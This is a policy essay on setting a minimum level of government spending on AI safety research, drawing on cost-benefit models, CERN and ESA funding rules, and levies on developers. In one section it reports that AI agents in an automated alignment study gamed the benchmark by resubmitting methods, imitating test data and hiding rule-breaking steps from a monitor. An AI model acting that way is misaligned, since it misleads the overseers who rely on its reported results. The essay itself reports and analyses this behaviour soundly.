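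Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of them, spending nothing was best in 33%, and an amount in between was best in fewer than 2%. A small budget like 0.01% of GDP was therefore almost never best. This results from the model's formula, in which the first $100 billion is nearly as effective per dollar as the first $1 million. But in a field as small as AI safety research, funders can back the most promising projects first, so early money should do considerably more than later money.

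### Most of the cost seems to be missing

The baseline answer also fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million.

The reason appears to be that Jones's equation uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but counts only one year's spending as the cost. If all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending is zero. It also drops to zero in every other row of the table except the last, which counts one future generation and still justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year.

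This doesn't show that governments should spend nothing, because Jones's 1% risk is low compared with what many AI researchers believe. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the full cost included, the best level of spending is about 8% of GDP a year. Raising one disputed number from 1% to 5% therefore moves the best level from nothing to more than most NATO members spend on defence, so a finance minister could not reasonably set a budget this way.

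In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. In Stanford GSB (2026), from the business school where he teaches, he makes a weaker claim, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". This claim is much easier to support because it requires only that the next few billion dollars be worth spending.

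### What would $10 billion have to achieve?

In a break-even analysis, analysts calculate how effective a programme must be to pay for itself, then ask whether that level of effectiveness is plausible. RAND used this method in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026), a study of a $10 billion American programme. According to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page about the study, RAND examined whether such an investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

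Jones's figures illustrate the method. A $10 billion programme costs about $29 for each of 340 million Americans. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of dying by about 3 in a million. If the risk from AI is 1%, the programme must reduce that risk by one part in 3,400 to break even.

On Jones's baseline curve, $10 billion lowers the risk by only about 1 in a million, which is too little to justify the spending. But that curve is based on a guess about the effect of spending $31 trillion, and there is little reason to expect it to be accurate for a programme 3,000 times smaller. A sceptic would have to believe that spending $10 billion on tests and methods, in a field that has never had so much public money, would remove less than a three-thousandth of the danger. This is possible, especially if developers ignore the results, but it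 is harder to defend than doubting that 1% of GDP would be well spent.

A programme could also pay for itself by preventing accidents, even if AI posed no risk of extinction. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become a regular cost, and cites scenarios in which a single accident costs millions to billions of dollars. Preventing ten accidents of $1 billion each would cover the $10 billion. But Jackson's remedies focus more on how companies and countries use AI and recover from failures than on research on the models, so much of that spending would fall outside a minimum that covers only AI safety research.

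Break-even analysis can show that a programme is probably worth its cost, but not that it is the right size. Even if a $10 billion programme is worth its cost, a $5 billion one might achieve nearly as much, and a $20 billion one might also be worth its cost.

### Should the budget match spending on military threats?

Some supporters of higher spending argue that if AI could kill as many people as a war, governments should spend similar amounts on preventing both. European NATO members and Canada spend about 2.3% of GDP on defence. By this reasoning, a British government that thought AI a tenth as dangerous as its military threats would spend 0.23% of GDP on AI safety, or about £7 billion a year. That is more than 100 times the £60 million a year the UK had planned for its AI Security Institute before October 2026.

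The comparison shows that voters accept large bills for protection against events that may never happen, but it is a much weaker guide to how large the budget should be. The right budget depends on how much danger another pound removes, which can differ completely between two equally large threats. If £1 billion would halve the first threat and do nothing about the second, a government should spend it on the first and look for better ideas about the second.

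Defence budgets also don't measure danger very well, as the wide gaps between NATO members' spending show. An army knows roughly what another tank will cost and what it can be used for, but a government that funds ten times as much alignment research cannot be sure of getting ten times as many useful results.

### The yardsticks compared

The table applies the main yardsticks to a large ally, the United States, with GDP of $31 trillion, and a mid-sized one, Britain, with GDP of £3 trillion. American public spending on AI research was about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. For British spending, the table uses the AI Opportunities Action Plan, at £500 million a year, as a rough substitute.

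| Yardstick | United States, per year | Britain, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | $310bn | £30bn |
| 0.01% of GDP | $3.1bn | £300m |
| One third of public AI research | $1.1bn | About £167m |
| 0.002% of GDP, the British institute's planned share before October 2026 | $620m | £60m |

For the United States, a minimum of 0.01% of GDP would be almost as much as the government's whole AI research budget. To meet it, Congress would have to approve a lot of new money, or agencies would have to stop nearly all their other AI research. The one-third share that scientists proposed in 2023 would be easier to reach by moving money, but it would still mean a big change in what agencies fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, an analysis of National Science Foundation grants, found that robustness received about 6% of AI funding a year, and interpretability and fairness about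 2% each. Raising that combined 10% to one third would more than triple it.

Proposals for particular programmes tend to be smaller still. The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on research into neuro-symbolic AI for uses where failures are dangerous. This kind of AI combines machine learning with explicit logical rules. The proposal amounts to $300 million a year, or about 0.001% of American GDP.

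None of these yardsticks is based on a calculation of what the money would achieve. Of the two middle ones, 0.01% of GDP is the better basis for a joint minimum because it doesn't fall when a government cuts its spending on AI research. Whether it is too much depends on how much money the field can use productively.

### How many researchers are there?

Stephen McAleese estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. The technical group grew 26% a year from about 300 people in 2022.

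These estimates assume that one researcher costs $500,000 a year, including salary, computing and support staff. If the United States and Britain each spent one third of their public AI research budgets on safety, they would together spend about $1.3 billion a year, enough for 2,650 researchers. Growing at 26% a year, the technical field would take six or seven years to reach that size. If both countries spent 0.01% of GDP instead, the total would be $3.5 billion a year, enough for 7,000 researchers, and the field would take ten or eleven years to grow that large. Spending 1% of GDP in the United States alone would pay for 620,000 researchers.

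These sums probably exaggerate the problem. McAleese counted mainly people at organisations that work on AI safety. Many more people study robustness, bias or testing in ordinary computer science departments, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's count of 56,000 papers suggests. A machine-learning researcher doesn't need to retrain for years to work on safety, and a secure grant would persuade some to switch. The new money would pay for engineers and equipment as well as researchers.

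Many people are also interested in the field. More than 3,700 applied for a single policy fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But they applied to work on policy, and a large pool of beginners doesn't help much if too few experienced people can supervise them. Britain's Alignment Project, which funded 60 projects in its first round, also depends on senior researchers to judge which proposals are promising.

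Choosing between research directions is a problem for the whole field. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) says that uncertainty about which technical directions to pursue is partly holding back progress on making AI reliable and secure. More money lets funders try more directions at once, but somebody still has to judge the results. The commenter who questioned Jones's assumptions feared that $100 billion a year would do more harm than good, since people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger. A few billion dollars is much less likely to overwhelm good judgement, but the worry is reasonable for any amount that arrives faster than people can assess proposals.

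Computing power is easier to buy than experience, since governments can rent processors within weeks. Much useful research also uses small models that anyone can download. But developers control the access needed to study unreleased models or the inner workings of the most advanced ones. If allies spent more without securing that access, much of the new money might go to the problems that are easiest to study from outside.

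### The doubling of the NIH budget

When research funding rises quickly and then slows, grants can become harder to win, as happened in American medical research. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress roughly doubled the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, from less than $14 billion to about $27 billion. Afterwards, the budget grew more slowly than the cost of research. Universities had meanwhile built laboratories and hired scientists who needed their own grants. Applications kept rising, and the share that succeeded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

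The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen described this in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008). They argued for steadier growth and worried especially about young scientists, who had trained during the boom and were seeking their first grants after it ended.

A sudden increase causes trouble even if nobody later cuts the budget. Suppose an agency spends $400 million a year on four-year grants, and a quarter of them end each year, freeing $100 million for new grants. The agency's budget then doubles to $800 million, either at once or in four yearly steps of $100 million.

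| Year | New grants if the budget doubles at once | New grants if it rises in four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500m | $200m |
| 2 | $100m | $200m |
| 3 | $100m | $200m |
| 4 | $100m | $200m |
| 5 | $500m | $200m |

After a sudden doubling, the agency has to find five times the usual number of good projects in the first year. A student who finishes in the second year competes for a fifth as much money as was available in the first. If the increase is spread over four yearly steps, the agency awards the same amount every year and still reaches $800 million in the fourth. It could also smooth out a sudden increase by holding money back or varying the length of its grants, but budget rules often require agencies to spend their money within the year.

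The extra medical research was not necessarily wasted. ARI, an advocacy group that wants more federal money for making AI trustworthy, points out that NIH funding in general has increased innovation and patenting in biotechnology without crowding out private investment. The NIH was also much larger and older than any AI safety funder, and better able to handle growth of about 15% a year. A small field can grow faster in percentage terms, but it has fewer experienced people to deal with mistakes.

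### Could automated researchers use the money?

If AI systems can do safety research, a shortage of people matters less. The best evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study carried out largely at Anthropic. It tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception, inventing facts, and agreeing with a user who is wrong. Public benchmarks already exist for each of these faults.

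For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed methods for retraining a small model, and tested them. Each method trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. For up to 48 hours, the agents could see one another's scores and build on the best ideas. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

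The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvement also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

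The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not treat it as a direct contest between people and machines. The researchers submitted an idea and could not improve it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck will have raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. People would need to provide more than one benchmark, because agents that worked on only one did not find methods that generalised.

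Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded it. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score, while others imitated the benchmark in their training data or hid a step that broke the rules. The rate is low, but it includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught. The program that approved each method before it ran was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share blind spots with the agents it checked.

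The problems were also unusually easy to check. No benchmark can show whether a much more capable system would behave well in a situation that nobody has tested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many such vague and hard-to-supervise tasks. On these tasks, automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. More automated research could then make developers more confident in a system that was still dangerous.

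Automation therefore changes the limit on spending but does not remove it. At $4 an hour, $100 million buys 25 million hours of work by AI agents, not counting the cost of processors for training. If each 100 hours of that work took a person one hour to check, checking would occupy 125 people full time, about a fifth of McAleese's 600 technical researchers. Governments could sensibly spend a good deal on computing, and on people who build benchmarks and check results, well before the number of traditional research teams catches up. They would still need human researchers for problems where results can't be scored reliably, and those teams will grow slowly.

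### A minimum that rises in steps

Waiting for the field to grow is risky, because research that arrives after a dangerous system is of little use. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models when funders should spend their money, given that the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is uncertain. It recommends spending more now. When the median arrival date is 2030, the best schedule does between 12% and 39% better than spending at a constant rate, depending on how hard the safety problem is. With a median of 2050, the gain is between 2% and 12%. A serious limitation here is that the model assumes diminishing returns stay the same over time, although a field that has had time to train people can use money better.

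The best compromise is a spending minimum that starts low and rises on a fixed schedule. Allies could begin at 0.002% of GDP, the share Britain already planned to spend on its institute, and add 0.002% each year until they reach 0.01% in the fifth year.

| Year | Minimum, share of GDP | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | $620m | £60m |
| 2 | 0.004% | $1.24bn | £120m |
| 3 | 0.006% | $1.86bn | £180m |
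| 4 | 0.008% | $2.48bn | £240m |
| 5 | 0.010% | $3.1bn | £300m |

These amounts assume constant GDP. Equal steps help keep the supply of new grants steady, as in the example of the $400 million agency. Universities could also hire people in the second year knowing there should be money for them in the fifth. If the steps came every two years, spending would rise by an average of 22% a year, slightly more slowly than the number of technical researchers grew between 2022 and 2025. Yearly steps would be a strain if all the money went to research teams, but they look manageable if a large part goes to computing, benchmarks and testing at first.

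Governments that now spend very little would find the first step the hardest. A new institute could struggle to spend even 0.002% of GDP well in its first year, so the rules should let a government carry money over for a year or two, or pay it into another ally's programme. Otherwise officials would have to approve weak projects at the end of each year to meet the minimum.

Allies should also agree in advance on what would delay a step. They could ask independent reviewers to grade every application without telling them how much money was available. If the reviewers found fewer good proposals than the budget could fund, the minimum would stay the same for another year. It should not fall, because the scientists hired under the earlier steps would still need to be paid.

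## Can a commitment be made to last beyond the government that signs it?

A government can make a promise to fund AI safety research awkward or expensive to break, but it usually cannot stop a later parliament from voting less money. The arrangements that last longest tend to make payment the default, so a new government has to act, and often give notice, before the money stops. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has billed its members this way since the 1950s, and only two have left, one of which later rejoined.

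Suppose Britain and the United States adopt the minimum that rises from 0.002% to 0.01% of GDP over five years, starting in 2027. Britain has to hold an election by August 2029, and the United States will have a new president in January of that year. The last two years, 2030 and 2031, account for 60% of the five-year total. The governments that sign would therefore get credit for a commitment that later governments would mostly have to fund.

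The benefits of the research may take years to appear. A finance minister who cuts the programme in 2030 saves money at once, and if the cut contributes to an accident in 2035, few voters will connect the two. Writing the commitment into law offers limited protection, since British ministers abandoned the 0.7% aid target without repealing the Act that contained it.

### How CERN bills its members

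The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires each CERN member to pay a share of the budget based on its average national income over the three latest years with available statistics. The Council, where every member has one vote, resets the shares every three years. It adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, so a government that loses the vote still owes its share.

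CERN says its 25 members owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026. Germany pays 20.4%, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.2%. Britain's contribution of 186 million francs is more than twice the £60 million a year it had planned for its AI Security Institute. CERN also raised members' contributions by 0.39% for 2026, in line with an index of its costs, whereas the institute's planned budget stayed the same in cash terms.

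CERN's convention discourages countries from waiting for others to pay first. A state that joins late makes a special contribution towards equipment the other members have already bought, which reduces what those members owe. A safety fund could copy this rule, but it would be less effective because much of the fund's output would be published papers that a country could read without joining, whereas CERN has accelerators to share.

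Members cannot leave the convention quickly. None could give notice in its first seven years, and withdrawal now takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which a member gives notice. A government that gave notice in March 2027 would owe contributions until December 2028, so it could not use the saving to balance its next budget and might face an election before it saved any money.

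The penalties for not paying are milder. A member loses its vote once its debts exceed its contributions for the current year and the previous one, unless two thirds of the members accept that the cause was beyond its control. The same majority can also expel a member that fails to meet its obligations. Members can take disputes about the convention to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force a parliament to approve the money.

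### Why countries left

Yugoslavia gave notice to leave CERN on 29 September 1961, seven years to the day after CERN's convention took effect, and left at the end of that year. It had struggled to pay, according to CERN's *Member states*. Spain received discounts of 50%, 35% and 20% on its contributions for 1964, 1965 and 1966. It asked for another 35% off from 1967, but CERN's finance committee refused, and Spain left at the end of 1968. It rejoined in 1983, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Serbia and Slovenia, both once part of Yugoslavia, have also joined.

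In both cases a government found its bill too high. A fund that wants to keep poorer members should therefore make discounts easier to get than they were for Spain. CERN's convention already lets the Council reduce a bill for special circumstances, including low income per head. More recently, CERN waived Ukraine's whole contribution for 2026 because of the Russian invasion and asked the full members to cover it in proportion to their shares. Ukraine, an associate member, would have owed about 1 million francs, so the waiver added less than 0.1% to the full members' bills.

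Austria came close to leaving CERN in 2009. Its membership fee took about 70% of its budget for international research, according to *Archive for Austria* on the blog telescoper, and the government wanted to spread the money across more projects. AFP's *Austria to pull out of European CERN institute* (2009) quotes the physicist Walter Thirring calling the decision "a catastrophe". Membership could not have ended before late 2010, and the plan still needed formal approval. The chancellor overruled the science minister within weeks, and Austria is still a member.

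The notice period mattered because Austria had physicists who used CERN and would use the time to object. An AI safety fund might have no such supporters in a member country without its own safety researchers. Spending some of the money on training people in every member country could make the fund last longer, even if the best research happened elsewhere.

### What ESA makes compulsory

All members of the European Space Agency (ESA) pay assessed contributions, based on national income, towards its basic activities and space science programme, according to ESA's *Funding*. They choose whether to join the other programmes, such as telecommunications and Earth observation, and how much to pay. The Space Review puts the mandatory share at about 20% of the budget.

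ESA's mandatory science budget has been fairly steady for 20 years. In November 2025 members agreed to raise it by 3.5% a year above inflation until 2028, and ESA (2025) gives the five-year total as €3.8 billion, or about €1.70 a year for each European citizen. The optional programmes let members pledge much more when they want to. At the same meeting, members pledged a record €22 billion for the next three years, 32% more than in 2022, or 17% after inflation, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025).

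But members can also leave optional programmes or put less into them. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* reports that Britain cut its total pledge from €1.88 billion to €1.71 billion at that meeting, and that its share of the budget fell from 11.2% to 7.7%. Britain could not have reduced its mandatory rate on its own.

ESA's division between mandatory and optional programmes could be applied to AI safety research. Space science produces knowledge that every country can use, while a telecommunications programme may help the funding country's own companies. Alignment research is closer to space science in this respect, and testing is closer to telecommunications, so allies could make alignment research mandatory and leave some of the testing optional.

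ESA members also expect contracts for their companies roughly in proportion to what they pay. This gives ministers a local reason to defend the spending. CERN uses a weaker version for supplies. It divides a country's share of contract value by its share of the budget, and its *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes a member with a result below 1 as "poorly balanced". If British firms won 10% of the contracts while Britain paid 15.1% of the budget, the result would be 0.66.

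Requiring a fund to award research grants in proportion to each country's contribution would be risky. A fund that had to return 2% of its grants to a country paying 2% of the budget might reject a good Canadian project to fund a mediocre one in that country. Spreading computing contracts and fellowships among members would do less damage, because it is easier to judge the quality of a data centre than the promise of a new idea.

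### A joint project for AI safety

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER. It would have its own engineers, a lot of computing power, and access to companies' models by agreement. The paper argues that states could use the project to jointly fund research that might otherwise be underfunded. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give governments a reason to join.

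Ho and colleagues don't set out how members would share the cost. Members could use CERN's income-based formula, but the project would then depend heavily on the United States. The United States produces a little under half of the combined GDP of the countries that signed the Seoul statement of 2024, counting the EU as a whole, so it would owe about $470 million of a $1 billion budget. No member of CERN pays much more than a fifth of the budget, so the laboratory could survive any one of them leaving. If the United States left a joint safety project, the others would have to nearly double their payments or cut the work by nearly half.

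CERN's Council can cap the largest share. A cap of 25% would make the project less dependent on the United States, but the other members would have to pay about 40% more than the formula required. It would also lower the bill for the United States, which has the most to gain from the research. Even then, Congress might not accept paying a quarter of the budget for one vote among many.

The project's main practical problem is access to models, which money would not solve. Companies may fear that outside researchers could copy a model's weights or learn how to build a rival. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, protecting information inside the project, and matching access to the task. Researchers can develop tests and look for dangerous behaviour through an ordinary connection to the model. Interpretability work needs the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest models.

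They also warn that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems, where their work might be most useful. Joint appointments would reduce this risk. They leave open whether such a project is the best way to do the research. A fund for work in existing universities and institutes could use the same assessed contributions, move fewer people and start sooner.

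### Promises that depend on other promises

A treaty can also partly solve the problem of who pays first. CERN's convention took effect only once seven states had ratified it. These had to include Switzerland, as host, and together account for at least 75% of the contributions, so no founder risked paying for a laboratory that the others had decided not to build. Governments began signing in July 1953, and the convention came into force 15 months later.

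In the simplest version of the game Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman studied in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), each person offers money towards a project with a known cost. If the offers cover the cost, the project goes ahead; otherwise, everyone gets their money back. They showed that self-interested people can end up funding a project worth more to them than it costs, because each has a reason to pay if the project would fail without their money. The result assumes that people know how much the project is worth to one another, which allied governments know only roughly.

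The three allies from the earlier example can use the same device. Splitting the best total of 10 in proportion to what each gained left the two smaller allies worse off than if the largest paid 6 alone. If they instead promise 8.2, 1.4 and 0.4, on condition that the total reaches 10, all three gain.

| Ally | Net benefit if the largest pays 6 alone | Net benefit if they pay 6, 3 and 1 | Net benefit if they pay 8.2, 1.4 and 0.4 |
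|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 4.75 | 7.82 | 5.62 |
| Middle | 5.38 | 3.91 | 5.51 |
| Smallest | 1.79 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| Total | 11.92 | 13.03 | 13.03 |

If the allies' GDPs are in the same ratio of 6, 3 and 1, a uniform percentage of GDP produces the middle split. At any uniform rate, the middle ally's net benefit is at most 3.91 and the smallest ally's is at most 1.30, so both prefer to let the largest pay alone. Under the split that all three accept, where an equal rate would be 0.01% of GDP, the largest ally would pay about 0.014%, the middle one 0.005% and the smallest 0.004%.

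An equal percentage would provide a single headline figure that is easy to explain and looks fair, but the allies with the least to gain may refuse it. A sliding scale is more likely to attract them, although American voters might well ask why they should pay nearly three times the rate of a rich middle-sized country.

However, the comparison depends on what the smaller allies expect to happen without a deal. If they expect the largest ally to pay nothing, the middle ally would have to buy 3 units by itself, for a net benefit of only 0.30, and would much prefer the uniform split, which gives it 3.91. The American institute's budget in 2024 was a much smaller share of GDP than Britain's planned spending, so allies have some reason not to count on Washington. A uniform percentage may therefore be more acceptable now than the theory of free riding would lead us to expect.

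The condition also has to be credible. If the middle ally dropped out and the others went ahead, the largest would pay 8.2 for a total of 8.6 and end up with 4.71, slightly less than it gets without any deal. The largest would therefore have reason to let the agreement fail, which gives the middle ally a reason to pay. But if the smallest ally kept its 0.4, the other two would still do better by continuing with 9.6 than by giving up. The smallest could work this out and refuse to pay. CERN's 75% rule allowed for this by letting the laboratory start without every small state. Small allies may need another reason to join, such as access to test results or a seat on the body that chooses projects.

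A starting condition does not bind anyone permanently. Allies could renew it each year, so that a member's duty to pay lapses if the others' contributions fall below 75% of the agreed total. That would reassure a government that feared paying alone, but the whole arrangement could collapse if one member withdrew. Because nearly half the contributions come from the United States, a cut in a single US budget could end every other member's duty to pay.

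### Matching, multi-year budgets and endowments

A matching fund makes one contributor's payment depend on another's. American law has long limited the US share of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria to a third of all contributions, so other donors must give two dollars for each American dollar. Those donors can tell their parliaments that cutting their own contributions would also cost the fund American money. A similar rule for AI safety could double the effect of a small ally's spending if a larger ally matched it dollar for dollar.

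Matching spreads cuts as well as increases. If other donors reduce a fund by $200 million and the American limit is already binding, the United States has to withhold another $100 million. The limit also does not require Congress to provide the full third it allows. Matching can therefore encourage governments that want to pay, but it does little to stop a government that has changed its mind from cutting its contribution.

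Multi-year appropriations give an agency several years of money in one vote. They are firmer than the plans Britain published for its AI Security Institute, which ministers can revise. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated about $52.7 billion for semiconductors over five years, but it only authorised higher budgets for the National Science Foundation (NSF) and left the funding to later Congresses. The Act authorised about $15.6 billion for the NSF for 2024, and the agency received about $9.1 billion.

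A new government can redirect even firmly committed money. The Biden administration had set up a non-profit, Natcast, to run a national semiconductor research centre, and in 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion intended for it. Natcast did not survive the change of government, although the appropriation did. An allied agreement that relied on multi-year budgets would need to specify the research being funded and limit ministers' power to redirect the money.

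An endowment removes the money from the annual budget. If a fund earns 3% a year after inflation, £2 billion can pay for £60 million of research every year without shrinking in real terms. Britain would need a £10 billion fund to spend 0.01% of GDP, or £300 million a year. These sums keep spending constant in real terms, so it falls as a share of a growing economy. If GDP grows by 1.5% a year and the £60 million has to keep pace, the fund needs £4 billion instead of £2 billion.

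Britain tried to make a commitment to innovation last by creating Nesta in 1998 with an endowment from the National Lottery, which later reached £250 million. When the government abolished Nesta as a public body in 2012, the endowment passed to a charity of the same name, which still operates. An organisation that relied on annual funding would probably have closed.

A permanent endowment is hard to defend when the most useful spending may come in the next decade. A fund that paid out £60 million a year for 20 years and then closed would need only about £890 million at the same rate of return. It could also spend more in the early years if researchers had good projects. Ministers would still have to find the whole sum at the start and give up control of it. Trustees might keep paying for a line of research after the field had moved on, so an outside review every few years would be sensible.

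### Should AI developers pay a levy?

A levy set in law continues unless parliament repeals it, so supporters of safety research would need to defend it only when someone challenged it. To keep an ordinary research programme going, they would have to persuade parliament to vote it more money every year.

Another good argument for charging AI developers is that they create much of the risk. A company that releases a dangerous model early collects the extra revenue, while strangers may bear most of the cost of an accident. A charge shifts some of that cost to the company and its customers. It also addresses the objection that taxpayers shouldn't pay for research that makes a private product safer.

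A levy on computing and infrastructure spending could raise large sums. Gan reports from Anthropic's registration statement that the company spent $5.56 billion on these in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a 1% levy would raise about $220 million a year from Anthropic alone. A year earlier, when the company spent $1.39 billion a quarter, it would have raised about $56 million a year. Receipts would grow with the industry, and perhaps with the danger, but could collapse if investors lost interest. A reserve fund would help smooth them.

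A charge on advanced chips would be easier to collect, because few companies make them. Gan notes that Jones ends a paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the processors used for most AI work, should pay for safety research. But a chip tax would also fall on hospitals and weather forecasters, who do nothing to create the risk. A levy on developers above a certain size would be better targeted, though governments would have to rely on the developers' accounts to assess it, and it would give developers a reason to move computing abroad.

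### What should give way to safety research?

Gan uses a model to examine the related question of whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research on more capable models. In the starting case, a single company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from automating coding to surpassing top human experts in every field. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, and stresses that it is not an estimate.

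Taking computing from customers reduces their services now but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new danger arrives but also delays the better services that customers would get from a finished system. The choice depends partly on the share of computing that customers would receive once capability research was complete. In the baseline, taking computing from customers sacrifices less if that share is above 63.5%. Below that, some should come from capability research too.

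The answer changes if research starts with more than about 64% of the computing. Cutting capability research is then cheaper, however much computing customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that such a company should get extra safety computing by slowing capability work, but acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and internal use.

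The model gives some indirect support for a levy on computing used for capability research over a levy on sales. It contains no prices or taxes, so it cannot show who would bear the cost in money. The computing levy would be better aimed but harder to run. Anthropic manages its computing as one pool and does not plan it by individual use. Its estimate that safety received about 6% of research computing relied on rough labels for a single week. If a levy exempted safety work, companies would also have an incentive to label more of their research as safety.

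Gan also finds that the timing of safety work matters a great deal. Giving safety a constant share of about 15% of computing, taken from customer services, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating safety work at the start, with the same loss of services, lowers it to 51%. The best schedule gives safety more than a third of computing at first and returns to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. A fixed-rate levy does almost the reverse, because it raises most of its money after the industry has grown. Governments could borrow against later receipts to spend more at the start.

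The result about timing depends on several assumptions, including that the danger ends when the 18 months are over and that learning depends on safety's share of computing rather than the amount it receives. If safety research needs ever more computing to keep up with larger models, the case for spending early is weaker. The result is still a reason not to wait for levy receipts before building the field.

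### When the regulated pay

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a useful precedent. Drug companies have paid it fees to review new medicines since 1992, and these now cover roughly two thirds of the cost of its human drugs programme. The fees have helped the agency hire reviewers and make decisions faster. But Congress has to renew the system every five years, after the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry. Critics argue that this encourages the agency to treat companies as clients and to value speed too highly.

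An AI safety institute funded by a levy on developers could face a conflict of interest. If the levy were 1% of developers' spending on computing, and the institute persuaded them to cut this spending by 20% because a model was dangerous, it would cut its own budget by 20%. The law could avoid this by requiring the levy to go into a separate fund that pays the institute a fixed sum each year. The companies should have no say in how much the institute gets or what it studies.

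The American law on drug fees also lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set level, which makes it harder for legislators to replace public money with company money. Without a similar condition, a levy that raised £60 million could allow a finance minister to withdraw the £60 million already in the budget. The institute would then have no more money than before and would depend more on the companies it tests.

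A levy can also end when those who pay it vote against it. In 2021, British potato growers and other horticultural producers voted against the compulsory levies that funded research on their crops, and the government then ended them. Many growers believed they got too little in return. AI developers would probably make the same complaint about research that found faults in their products, so a levy for safety research should not depend on their consent.

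### Voluntary money from companies

Companies can already give far more than most governments spend. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to technical solutions for "AI resilience". It did not specify how it would divide the money or set a date for spending it all. Spread over ten years, a tenth of the money would provide $250 million a year for AI resilience, and half would provide $1.25 billion a year, about twice the first American step in the proposed minimum.

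Resilience is also a wider category than safety research, and could include defending hospitals against AI-assisted attacks. The foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, so its ability to pay depends on the success of a company whose models safety researchers need to examine. An independent board could still choose grants fairly, but recipients might hesitate to publish findings that would lower the company's value.

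OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing to AI safety research is a reason for caution. In May 2024, the company dissolved the team responsible for that research. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had published no record of how much it had set aside or used.

Gan observes a similar gap in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with outside auditors assessing their controls, but the accord does not set aside computing power for safety research. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed the accord without learning whether safety work had grown.

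Gifts of computing power, such as the one Nvidia offered British researchers in October 2026, can help a university run experiments it could not otherwise afford. They help safety only if safety researchers get a definite share. They also don't pay for staff, and the equipment or credits may run out before a project ends.

Company gifts may be best used to add to a public minimum without counting towards it. The Alignment Project, led by a public institute, already accepts company money. A company that wanted to commit for longer could transfer cash or shares to an independent endowment at the start. Researchers could then study the company's models critically for years without asking the company for the next payment.

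## Which governments could agree on a minimum now?

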